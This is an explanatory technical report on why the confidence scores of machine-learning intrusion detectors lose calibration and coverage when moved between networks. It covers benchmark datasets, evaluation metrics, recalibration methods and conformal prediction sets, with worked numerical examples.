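# Calibrated confidence under distribution shift: cross-dataset failures in AI intrusion detection

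## How an intrusion detector is built, scored and tested

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or a computer for signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds them. Older systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. Many newer ones use machine learning. Engineers train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on traffic with labels such as "benign" or "denial of service". For each new connection, the classifier outputs a label and a score, usually between 0 and 1. Users tend to read the score as the probability that the label is right.

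A detector's confidence score is based on patterns in its training data, but another network has different users, services and attackers. Researchers call any difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use *distribution shift*. Under shift, the detector's labels may become less accurate. Its scores may also stop matching how often it is right, sometimes while accuracy still looks acceptable.

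### From packets to a score

Fetching a small web page takes perhaps ten packets, which open the connection, carry the request and reply, and close the connection. Most machine-learning detectors work from a flow record, a single row of statistics about the whole conversation, instead of processing each packet. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes how one widely used tool, CICFlowMeter, builds these records. The first packet determines which direction counts as forward, and the tool computes sizes, counts and timings for each direction separately. A TCP flow normally ends when the two machines close the connection. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no closing signal, so a UDP flow ends after a timeout that the user chooses, for example 600 seconds. Each record has more than 80 features, including the duration, the average packet size and the longest gap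 between packets.

FKIE-CAD, a German research group that catalogues security datasets, reproduces a complete record from the benchmark NSL-KDD, which has 41 features per connection. The record begins 0, tcp, http, SF, 281, 1951. These values mean that the connection lasted less than a second, used TCP to reach a web service, opened and closed properly, and carried 281 bytes to the server and 1,951 bytes back. Many of the remaining fields describe neighbouring connections, for example by counting recent ones to the same host. The label at the end is "normal".

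A classifier needs numbers on comparable scales. Alalawi (2026) prepares the data in a typical way in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, a single-author study on two laboratory benchmarks. Each common value of a text feature, such as "tcp" or "http", gets its own column of zeros and ones. For each numerical feature, Alalawi subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both computed from the training portion alone. The result is the feature vector, x. The same scaling applies to every later flow, so a transfer that was unusually large on the training network still counts as unusually large on a network where such transfers are routine.

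One of Alalawi's classifiers is a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree puts a series of yes-or-no questions to the feature vector (is the duration above some value?) and ends in a leaf, where some of the training flows also ended. In the standard version the tree's output for a class is the share of that class among the training flows in the leaf, and the forest averages over its T trees:

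score for class k = (1/T) × (share of k in the leaf of tree 1 + … + share of k in the leaf of tree T)

The class with the highest score becomes the label. A score of 0.9 for "attack" is computed from the training flows that share leaves with the new flow. Other classifiers compute their scores differently, but they also fit them to the training data. Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If the detector is calibrated on the network at hand, nine in ten flows with a score of 0.9 are attacks.

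### What operations centres do with scores

Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), a team of analysts who decide which ones to investigate, a process called triage. Most alerts are false and there are more of them than the analysts have time for, according to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), which attributes this to imperfect detection rules and the rarity of attacks. When attacks are rare, even a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of benign flows can produce mostly false alerts. If one flow in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 flows produce 95 true alerts and 999 false ones.

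Security operations centres use scores to remove alerts from the queue and to rank the rest. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) places suppression before ranking. Published ranking models combine an alert's confidence with its severity, the importance of the affected machine, unusual user behaviour, matches with known threats and the timing of other alerts. In the scheme described in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, analysts start with the highest risk score and work down the list until they run out of time, because manually set thresholds usually let through too many alerts or too few.

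Some systems close alerts without human review. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one called AACT, which closes benign alerts and escalates critical ones by imitating analysts' past actions. In the experimental system of *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reads each alert and returns a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system closes the alert if the verdict is benign and the confidence is at least 0.7, or 0.9 in a stricter configuration. This confidence applies to the triage verdict and differs from a flow classifier's score, but an operator could attach the same kind of rule to either. *REFINE* (2026), on an automated triage agent, points out that a false alarm left open stays in the human queue, whereas a wrongly closed alert leaves an intrusion running. Its formal objective is to maximise accuracy while keeping recall, the share of real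 threats that the system escalates, equal to 1.

Sorting a queue of alerts uses only the order of their scores, while a rule that automatically closes alerts at a threshold of 0.7 uses the values themselves. If a change of network raised every score without altering their order, analysts would work through the same alerts in the same sequence, but the change could move many alerts across the threshold. Analysts also use the values directly. Alalawi describes operators treating a flow with a score of 0.9 as very likely an attack and one with 0.5 as uncertain.

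### The benchmark datasets

Real traffic is private and hard to label, so nearly all experiments on distribution shift use a handful of public datasets. Their makers usually run attacks on a laboratory network and label the flows afterwards. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, they matched each flow's addresses, ports and protocol against the attack schedule.

The dataset owners' pages do not always give class counts, so some of the counts below come from other sources. The NSL-KDD counts come from *A hybrid machine learning method*, and their totals agree with the file sizes that Alalawi reports. The CSE-CIC-IDS2018 counts come from the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets*, a collection of flow records re-extracted in the NetFlow format from older captures. The same collection lists 321,283 attacks for a version of UNSW-NB15 with 2,540,044 records, the total that UNSW, the Australian university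 that made the dataset, gives for the original. The CIC-DDoS2019 figure describes the data after cleaning and comes from *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The RT-IoT2022 counts come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository (2024).

| Dataset | Year | Origin of the traffic | Classes | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
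| NSL-KDD | 2009 | Reduced version of KDD'99, from a 1998 US military evaluation | Normal and 4 attack categories | 47% of training file, 57% of test file |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | Traffic generator in a university laboratory | Normal and 9 attack categories | 13% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 2018 | Testbed on Amazon's cloud with 420 machines and 30 servers as victims | Benign and 14 attack types | 12–13% |
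| CIC-DDoS2019 | 2019 | Testbed with simulated behaviour of 25 users | Benign and 13 attack types | About 97% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 2021 | Real background traffic with scripted browsing and attacks, mostly encrypted attacks on websites | 2 benign and 4 attack categories | 7% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 2022 | Connected devices such as a smart bulb and a temperature sensor, with simulated attacks | 4 normal and 9 attack patterns | 53%, or 90% without Amazon Alexa flows |

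The last column describes particular files, and processing can change its values greatly. In the University of Queensland's versions of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, about one flow in eight is an attack. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* removes duplicates and faulty rows from another export of the same dataset, leaving 875,951 flows, of which 160,939 are benign and 82% are attacks. The number of flows also depends on how they are extracted from the captures. Three successive NetFlow versions of this dataset contain 8.4, 18.9 and 20.1 million flows. In RT-IoT2022, Alexa speakers account for 86,842 of the 99,349 normal flows in the repository's list, so comparing results on this dataset requires checking whether each study's file includes them.

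NSL-KDD is also limited by its age. Its traffic dates from 1998 and, according to FKIE-CAD's *kdd cup 1999*, came partly from scripts and partly from people carrying out complex tasks. NSL-KDD removes the many duplicate records in KDD'99, which had biased classifiers towards frequent kinds of traffic. Its publisher, the University of New Brunswick, acknowledges that it still may not represent existing networks well. Researchers keep using it, in part because its test file contains attack types that are missing from the training file.

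### What the measures measure

With two classes, every prediction falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are attacks that the detector flags and false negatives (FN) are attacks that it misses. False positives (FP) are benign flows that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are benign flows that it leaves alone. The common measures combine these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all flows.
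- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector catches.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign flows that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged flows that are attacks.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each class in turn and takes the plain average, so a rare class weighs as much as a common one.
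- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]. It is the correlation between true and predicted labels: 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for no relation, negative when the predictions tend to be the wrong way round.

CIC-DDoS2019 shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. In a sample of 1,000 flows with its class balance, 970 are attacks and 30 are benign. A program that labels every flow an attack is right 970 times, an accuracy of 97%, but gives an analyst no way to tell one flow from another. A mediocre detector that catches 900 of the attacks and correctly passes 27 of the benign flows does help the analyst tell them apart, yet its accuracy is only 92.7%.

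| Measure | Always "attack" | Mediocre detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.970 | 0.927 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| False-positive rate | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.48 |

The useless program scores higher on accuracy but lower on macro-F1 and MCC, because it gets no benign traffic right. (Its MCC is undefined because the formula's denominator is zero, and software conventionally reports 0.) The false-positive rate is also enough to reject this program, but a detector that never flags anything has a perfect false-positive rate of 0. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an equivalent triage system, which dismisses every alert, creating no work for analysts but missing every attack.

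Precision changes with the class balance even when the detector stays the same. The detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate produced about ten false alerts for each true one when attacks were rare. On 100,000 flows with the class balance of CIC-DDoS2019, it would produce 92,150 true alerts and 30 false ones.

All these measures are computed from predicted labels, which come from applying a threshold to the scores or choosing the class with the highest score. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives. To compute it, one lowers the threshold from the highest score to the lowest, records precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Any change to the scores that keeps their order leaves AUPRC unchanged. Its chance level is the share of the positive class, which in the example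 is 0.97 when attacks are the positive class and 0.03 when benign flows are. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* therefore reports macro-AUPRC, the average of the AUPRCs for the two classes, which is about 0.5 for an uninformative score at any class balance.

### Three test designs

Researchers usually test a detector on a random split of one dataset, training on part of it and testing on the rest. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the password-guessing attack on the file server ran for 97 minutes on one February morning, from one machine against one target. A random split puts flows from that attack in both parts, so the test set contains near-copies of the training examples. A high score may then reflect what the detector learned about that one recording.

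Splitting by time is stricter than splitting at random, but what it tests depends on how the split is made. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* compares two time splits on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using the same models and features. One trains on the earliest 60% of flows within each class and tests on the later 40%, so every attack type appears on both sides. Macro-F1 was between 0.79 and 0.82, about the same as with a random split. The other trains on flows before a single cutoff time and tests on those after it. Because the dataset's creators ran different attacks on different days, seven attack families appeared only after the cutoff, and macro-F1 fell to about 0.02. Most of that fall comes from attack types missing from the training data and little from the passage of time, at least over a ten-day recording. The dataset also writes dates with the day first, so software that assumes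 the month comes first reduces the ten days to two.

An official test file supplied with a dataset can serve a similar purpose. The NSL-KDD test file contains 17 attack types that do not occur in its training file. In UNSW-NB15, the official training and test files have the same attack categories, and Alalawi notes that the dataset's designers found the two files to share a distribution. A result on "the official split" can therefore come from a test with new attack types or from a much milder one. Production data can also be split by time. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this with 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled in production, though the test part contained only 503 distinct feature patterns.

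In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one dataset, the source data, and test it on another, the target data, without retraining. This comes closest to installing a finished detector on someone else's network, and detectors often lose much of their accuracy. The two datasets must share features and labels. When *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* moved a detector from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to CIC-DDoS2019, only 24 column names matched, although the same tool had produced both files. For example, one file used "pkt_len" and the other "packet_length". Matching the synonyms raised the number to 45. The only shared labels were "benign" and "distributed denial of service", so the experiment had to drop every other kind of attack. The results of such a test reflect changes in both the network and the range of attacks. Because both datasets here come from one institute and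 one tool, this test may also understate the gap between two unrelated networks.

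## Two meanings of reliable confidence: calibration and coverage

A detector's confidence can be reliable in two ways. Its probabilities can be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events occur. Or it can return a prediction set, a list of plausible labels for a network flow, with a guarantee that the list contains the true label in, say, 90% of cases. The share of flows whose set contains the true label is called coverage. A detector can have either calibrated probabilities or good prediction sets without having the other.

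### Calibration for the top label and for each class

Definitions of calibration differ in which flows they group together. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier as fully calibrated if, among all inputs given the same list of class probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. If a detector rates 1,000 flows as 70% benign, 20% denial of service and 10% scanning, then 700 should be benign, 200 denial of service and 100 scans. Few flows share an identical list, so researchers usually check weaker conditions that use one probability from the list.

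Top-label calibration uses the highest probability, which is the detector's confidence in the label it reports. The vertical bar means "given that":

P(reported label is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c

Class-wise calibration looks at one class at a time, whether or not the detector reports that class:

P(true class is k | probability of class k = q) = q, for every class k and every q

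A detector can be calibrated for its top label but not for each class. Suppose it labels 1,000 flows as attacks and 1,000 as benign, all with confidence 0.8. If 700 of the attack labels and 900 of the benign labels are correct, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. But analysts see the attack alerts, and only 70% of those are correct.

### Measuring calibration: ECE and the Brier score

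Nobody can check these conditions exactly on a finite sample, because almost no two flows have precisely the same confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE). With n flows in total and n_b flows in bin b:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

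The following invented example has 1,000 flows and three bins.

| Confidence | Flows | Average confidence | Correct labels | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 651 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.06. This detector is overconfident in every bin. In the top bin, an average confidence of 0.98 implies 14 wrong labels among 700, but there are 49. This matters if an operator closes alerts automatically at high confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. This detector's points would lie below the diagonal, which marks perfect calibration.

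Class-wise ECE repeats the calculation for each class, replacing confidence with the predicted probability of that class and accuracy with its observed frequency. It then averages the results over the classes.

The Brier score needs no bins. For each flow, it compares the probability of every class with the truth, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

Brier score = average over flows of the sum over classes of (probability of class − truth)²

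A detector that gives an attack a probability of 0.9 and benign 0.1 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the flow is an attack, and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it is benign. Lower is better. (Some authors count only one of the two classes, which halves these values.)

The two-class case also shows what the Brier score rewards. Take all flows to which the detector gives attack probability p, and let q be the share of them that really are attacks. Their average Brier score is

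2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero when the stated probability p equals the true frequency q. The second is the refinement loss, which is zero only if each group of flows with the same score is all attacks or all benign traffic. The Brier score is called a proper loss because stating the true frequency always minimises it.

### Calibration is not ranking

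Two imaginary detectors show how far calibration and ranking can come apart. Both process 1,000 flows, of which 100 are attacks.

The first detector gives every attack a score of 0.6 and every benign flow a score of 0.4. Its AUPRC is 1, and at a threshold of 0.5 all its labels are correct. But its confidence in each label is 0.6 while its accuracy is 100%, so its ECE is 0.4.

The second detector gives every flow an attack probability of 0.1, the base rate. It always reports "benign" with confidence 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its scores do not help an analyst choose which flow to investigate. Kull and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of ECE and reliability diagrams, and recommend reporting proper losses and the error rate as well.

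In this example, even the Brier score is better for the useless base-rate detector (0.18, all refinement loss) than for the perfect ranker (0.32, all calibration loss). A function that turns 0.6 into 1 and 0.4 into 0 brings the perfect ranker's Brier score to zero. No function of the score can do the same for the base-rate detector, because it gives every flow the same score. Researchers therefore report calibration together with a measure of ranking or accuracy.

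### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins because predictions that are too high and too low cancel out within a bin. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) construct an extreme example in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, where all scores lie very close to 0.5. Cases in the middle half of the score range are always positive, and the rest are always negative. The true frequency at any single score is therefore 0 or 1, so the calibration error is about 0.5. But if the scores are split into two bins at 0.5, each bin is half positive and half negative, and the binned ECE is almost zero. They prove that, for a known distribution, binning never raises ECE above its true value but can make it far smaller. They also show that no method can certify a low unbinned ECE for continuously varying scores without assumptions about the data.

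Studies also choose their bins differently. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, whereas Alalawi uses 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions. The two choices can give different calibration errors for the same detector when most flows have a confidence above 0.99, because those flows all fall into one equal-width bin.

Small samples inflate the ECE estimate. Suppose a calibrated detector assigns confidence 0.9 to all ten flows in a bin. The gap is zero only if exactly nine labels are correct, which happens about 39% of the time. Otherwise chance alone produces a gap of at least 0.1. Because ECE uses absolute values, these gaps do not cancel across bins. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average estimate exceeds the true binned ECE by at most √(K/n), where K is the number of bins and n the number of flows. With 15 bins, this limit is 0.12 for 1,000 flows and 0.012 for 100,000.

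Kull and colleagues allow for chance with a statistical test, which they apply to an image classifier. They draw artificial labels from the classifier's own probabilities, so that it is calibrated for those labels by construction, and compute the ECE. Out of 10,000 such draws, 170 gave a higher ECE than the real labels did, a p-value of 0.017.

Rare classes barely affect top-label ECE. The NSL-KDD test file has 22,544 records, including 67 User-to-Root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights. If an otherwise calibrated detector labeled all 67 benign with confidence 0.99, ECE would rise by only about 0.003.

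Class-wise ECE weights every class equally, but within each class it still weights the bins by number of flows. Nearly all flows have a User-to-Root probability close to zero and are not User-to-Root attacks, so they contribute almost no error. On the NSL-KDD test file, Alalawi's XGBoost detector, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had an ECE of 0.002 for this class but caught only about 10% of its attacks. Neither number is precise, because the file has only 67 User-to-Root records.

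### Why operators need true probabilities

An operator who knows the relative cost of mistakes can derive the alert threshold directly. Suppose that a missed attack costs as much as r false alarms, and that a flow is an attack with probability p. Raising an alert has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the alert is false with that probability. Staying silent has an expected cost of r × p. An alert is the cheaper choice when

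1 − p ≤ r × p, which means p ≥ 1/(1 + r)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. It is about 0.17 if a miss is five times as bad and about 0.05 if it is twenty times as bad.

This rule works only if p is the true probability. Suppose a detector gives a group of flows an attack probability of 0.05, but 30% of them are attacks. At a ratio of ten, the rule suppresses alerts for these flows, and the expected cost is 3 per flow instead of the 0.7 it would be with alerts. The perfect ranker with scores of 0.4 and 0.6 would alert the operator to every flow because both scores exceed 1/11, even though it can separate attacks from benign traffic without error.

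Alalawi evaluated an XGBoost detector on the NSL-KDD test file, which includes attack types not seen in training, and counted each missed attack as ten false alarms. At a threshold of 1/11, the uncalibrated detector's errors averaged the equivalent of 1.65 false alarms per flow. Flagging every flow would have averaged only about 0.43, the share of benign flows in the file. After recalibration on labelled flows from the test file, the average at the same threshold was 0.13.

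Alalawi got the same result without calibration by searching the uncalibrated scores for the threshold with the lowest cost on the same labelled flows, which again gave a cost of 0.13. For a random forest, tuning the threshold gave a lower cost than recalibration. An operator with labelled local data and a single yes-or-no decision therefore doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Calibration is more useful when costs vary, for example because a miss on one server is worse than a miss on another. The operator can then compute each threshold from r instead of searching for it again.

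### Three ways to recalibrate a detector

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's scores with a fitted function and leaves the model unchanged. Engineers fit the function on labelled examples that the model did not train on. Most methods work with logits, the raw values that a classifier converts into probabilities. With two classes, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it back into a probability.

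**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces each probability with σ(a × z + b), where a scales the logit z and b shifts it. With a = 1 and b = −2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.72 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.12. If a is positive, the flows keep their order, but some cross the 0.5 threshold and get a different label.

**Temperature scaling** fits a single positive number T and divides the logits of all classes by it. With two classes and T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, which become 4.36 to 1, a probability of 0.81. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Values of T above 1 reduce confidence and values below 1 increase it. The class with the highest logit still has the highest logit after scaling, so temperature scaling never changes the predicted label or the accuracy. A random forest has no logits, so Alalawi uses the logarithms of its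 class probabilities.

**Isotonic regression** fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the one with the smallest squared error. Suppose five calibration flows have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and are benign, attack, benign, attack and attack, respectively. The second and third flows are in the wrong order, so the function gives both the average of their labels, and the five new probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can correct distortions of many shapes, but it needs more data. With only five flows, it produced probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. It can also create ties, as it did for the scores of 0.4 and 0.6.

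Platt scaling and isotonic regression handle one class at a time. For several classes, Alalawi fits a separate function for each class against all the others and rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1. This can change which class has the highest probability, and therefore the predicted label.

Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling. A 2005 study had found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks, but by 2017 larger networks were more accurate and often overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an old five-layer network. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

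Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, a multiclass extension of Platt scaling with thousands of parameters, overfitted the calibration data and raised ECE to 25.5%. Kull and colleagues later found that such flexible methods can often beat temperature scaling if a penalty keeps their parameters small. They also showed that fitting a single number, as temperature scaling does, is not always enough. After temperature scaling, one of their image classifiers was nearly calibrated for its top label, but a statistical test clearly rejected calibration for each class.

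Large networks are not always overconfident. According to Alalawi, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that several newer designs were both accurate and well calibrated.

All three methods assume that the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state explicitly. Each method fits a function to the relationship between scores and outcomes in the calibration data. If that relationship is different on another network, applying the function can leave the error unchanged or increase it. For this reason, Alalawi also tested recalibration with labelled target data.

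### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a classifier's scores into prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The user chooses an error budget α, such as 10%, and the method aims for coverage of at least 1 − α. It has four steps:

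1. Set aside n labelled flows that the detector did not train on.
2. For each of these flows, compute a conformal score of 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the true label. A high score means that the detector thought the true label unlikely.
3. Sort the conformal scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new flow, compute 1 minus the probability of every possible label. The prediction set contains each label for which the result is no greater than the threshold.

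With 99 calibration flows and an error budget of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.002. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.998 to enter a set. The table shows three new flows.

| Benign | Denial of service | Scanning | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9990 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | {benign} |
| 0.0005 | 0.9990 | 0.0005 | {denial of service} |
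| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | empty |

If the third flow is a denial-of-service attack, the detector predicts the right label with a probability of 0.85, but that label's conformal score is 0.15, far above the threshold of 0.002. The other labels are less probable and have even higher scores, so the prediction set is empty and coverage fails for this flow, even though the predicted label is correct.

Two labels cannot both have a probability of 0.998, so each prediction set here contains at most one label. The same is true for any threshold below 0.5. Uncertainty therefore produces empty sets, whereas it usually produces larger ones. A threshold of 0.6 would admit every label with a probability of at least 0.4, so some sets could contain two.

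Empty sets can be common without distribution shift. Suppose a detector is 99% accurate and its sets miss the true label for 10% of flows, as the error budget allows. The top label is wrong for only 1% of flows, so in at least 9% of flows the set misses the true label even though the top label is correct. In those cases the top label isn't probable enough to enter the set, so the set is empty. A smaller error budget reduces this effect by raising the threshold. With 99 calibration flows and a budget of 1%, for example, the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores.

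In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) studies detectors built on language models. Li treats an empty prediction set as an abstention and sends the flow to a human. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an alternative called adaptive prediction sets, which adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. They adjust this method so that it always returns at least one label.

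### Why exchangeability gives coverage

The guarantee assumes that the calibration flows and the new flow are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

In the example, there are 99 conformal scores from calibration flows and one from the new flow, computed with its true label. If there are no ties, exchangeability means that the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. The probability that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore exactly 90%. If it is, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it is no greater than the 90th smallest calibration score and the true label is in the set. In general, the probability that the new score does not exceed the k-th smallest of n calibration scores is k/(n + 1), and rounding the position up in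 the third step keeps this at or above 1 − α.

This argument does not require the detector to be accurate or its probabilities to be correct. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee would hold even if the conformal scores were random noise, but the sets would then be useless, random collections of labels.

The argument requires the new flow to resemble the calibration flows. Randomly dividing one recording into calibration and test flows makes them exchangeable, but calibrating on one company's network and using the detector on another's does not. If flows on the second network tend to have higher conformal scores, the new flow is no longer equally likely to take each position in the ranking, and coverage can fall to any level. Some versions of conformal prediction relax the assumption, for example by weighting calibration flows that resemble the new traffic more heavily.

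The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one, and the actual coverage with that set will be somewhat higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this coverage. With 99 calibration flows and a budget of 10%, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so coverage of 86% or 94% would not be unusual. With 1,000 flows, which they consider enough for most purposes, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

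### Average coverage can hide a class without any

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all flows, but not for each kind of flow. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for the larger group and never for the smaller, overall coverage is 90%.

In intrusion detection, attacks may be the smaller group. In HIKARI-2021, they make up about 7% of flows. If all benign traffic counts as one class, a method that returned the set {benign} for every flow would have about 93% coverage and miss every attack.

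Separate thresholds for each class can prevent this. The operator applies the third step to each class's calibration flows separately, and a label enters the set if its conformal score is no greater than the threshold for that label. If the flows within each class are exchangeable, every class has coverage of at least 1 − α.

Achieving coverage often requires larger sets. Suppose the detector gives many real attacks a low attack probability, so the threshold for "attack" is 0.97. Any flow with an attack probability of at least 0.03 will have "attack" in its set, including many benign flows, so analysts will see many sets that contain both labels.

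Each class also needs its own calibration data. With an error budget of 10%, a class with fewer than nine calibration flows has too few to set a threshold, so the method includes its label in every prediction set. In Alalawi's split of the NSL-KDD test file, the calibration part contains about 17 User-to-Root records. A conformal threshold for this class would be the highest of those scores, so it would depend on a single record.

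Per-class coverage is still an average over the flows in each class. Operators might prefer 90% coverage for every input, but Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can guarantee this in general. They recommend measuring coverage separately in groups that matter, such as flows that share a feature value or have prediction sets of the same size.

### Coverage is not calibration

Calibration concerns the probability assigned to a label, while coverage is how often a prediction set contains the true label. Improving one may leave the other unchanged. For example, temperature scaling can reduce a two-class detector's ECE from 0.2 to nearly zero. But it changes the label probabilities without changing their order, so if the operator then recomputes the conformal threshold, the prediction sets stay the same.

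Coverage also does not measure how far an analyst can trust a particular set. Suppose that 1,000 flows produce 500 sets with one label and 500 with two. If all the two-label sets contain the true label but 100 of the one-label sets do not, coverage is 90%, but an analyst who acts on the one-label sets is wrong 20% of the time. If instead 900 flows produce correct one-label sets and the other 100 produce empty sets, coverage is still 90%, but every label that appears is correct.

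When a flow arrives, an operator can see the size of its prediction set but does not have the true labels needed to compute calibration error or coverage. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, warns against treating set size as a measure of miscoverage, since the two are related but distinct. Empty sets and miscoverage did occur together in that study's cross-dataset tests, where at least 96% of the sets were empty and none contained the true label.

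## Kinds of distribution shift and what each does to confidence

Each flow has a feature vector x and a true label y. The source network produces pairs of the two with some joint probability P_s(x, y), and the target network produces them with P_t(x, y). Distribution shift means that these probabilities differ. Either one splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

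P(x) describes which flows occur, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label for a given flow. P(y) is the share of each class, and P(x | y) describes what flows in each class look like. A new network can change any of these. It can also bring attacks for which the detector has no label, or use different software to compute x from the packets. Moving a detector to a new network usually involves several of these changes at once, but they affect confidence differently.

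### Changed inputs

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the usual definition of this kind of shift, known as covariate shift:

P_s(x) ≠ P_t(x), but P_s(y | x) = P_t(y | x)

Suppose a company develops a detector on an office network and installs it at a film studio, where staff upload large video files all day. Large uploads are more common at the studio, but an upload with a given feature vector is equally likely to be data theft in both places.

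A perfect detector would stay calibrated after this move because its score would equal P(attack | x) for every flow, whatever the mix of traffic. A real detector is calibrated only on average. Suppose it gives a score of 0.8 to two types of upload, and that 90% of type A and 50% of type B are attacks. In the office, 75% of the flows with this score are type A, so the share of attacks is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, which matches the score. If the proportions are reversed at the studio, the share falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. The detector still gives 0.8, so it is now overconfident, even though the attack rate within each type has not changed.

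Calibration can also survive such a move. Dong and colleagues prove that a score has the same meaning on both networks exactly when, for every class k and every score s:

average of P(k | x) over source flows with score s = average of P(k | x) over target flows with score s

In the example, these averages are 0.8 and 0.6, so the condition fails. It would hold if the studio had ten times as many flows with a score of 0.8 but still had three type A flows for each type B flow. The condition is much weaker than requiring identical traffic on both networks.

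Under this condition, the relationship between scores and outcomes stays the same across datasets, even if the scores are miscalibrated. In an example by Dong and colleagues, the input is a single number x, centred on −0.5 in the source data and on 0.5 in the target data. The score is 1 − 0.25x², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. At both x = 1 and x = −1, the score is 0.75 and the true probability is 0.5, so a score of 0.75 is too high by 0.25 in both datasets. Recalibrating on source data would change 0.75 to 0.5, which would also be correct for the target.

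An operator cannot check the condition directly, because nobody knows P(attack | x). Dong and colleagues estimate it with an extra output layer trained on labelled source data. During training, they penalise differences between the source and target averages. But this estimate also comes from a fitted model, so it is least reliable for flows unlike the source data.

### Why models stay confident far from their data

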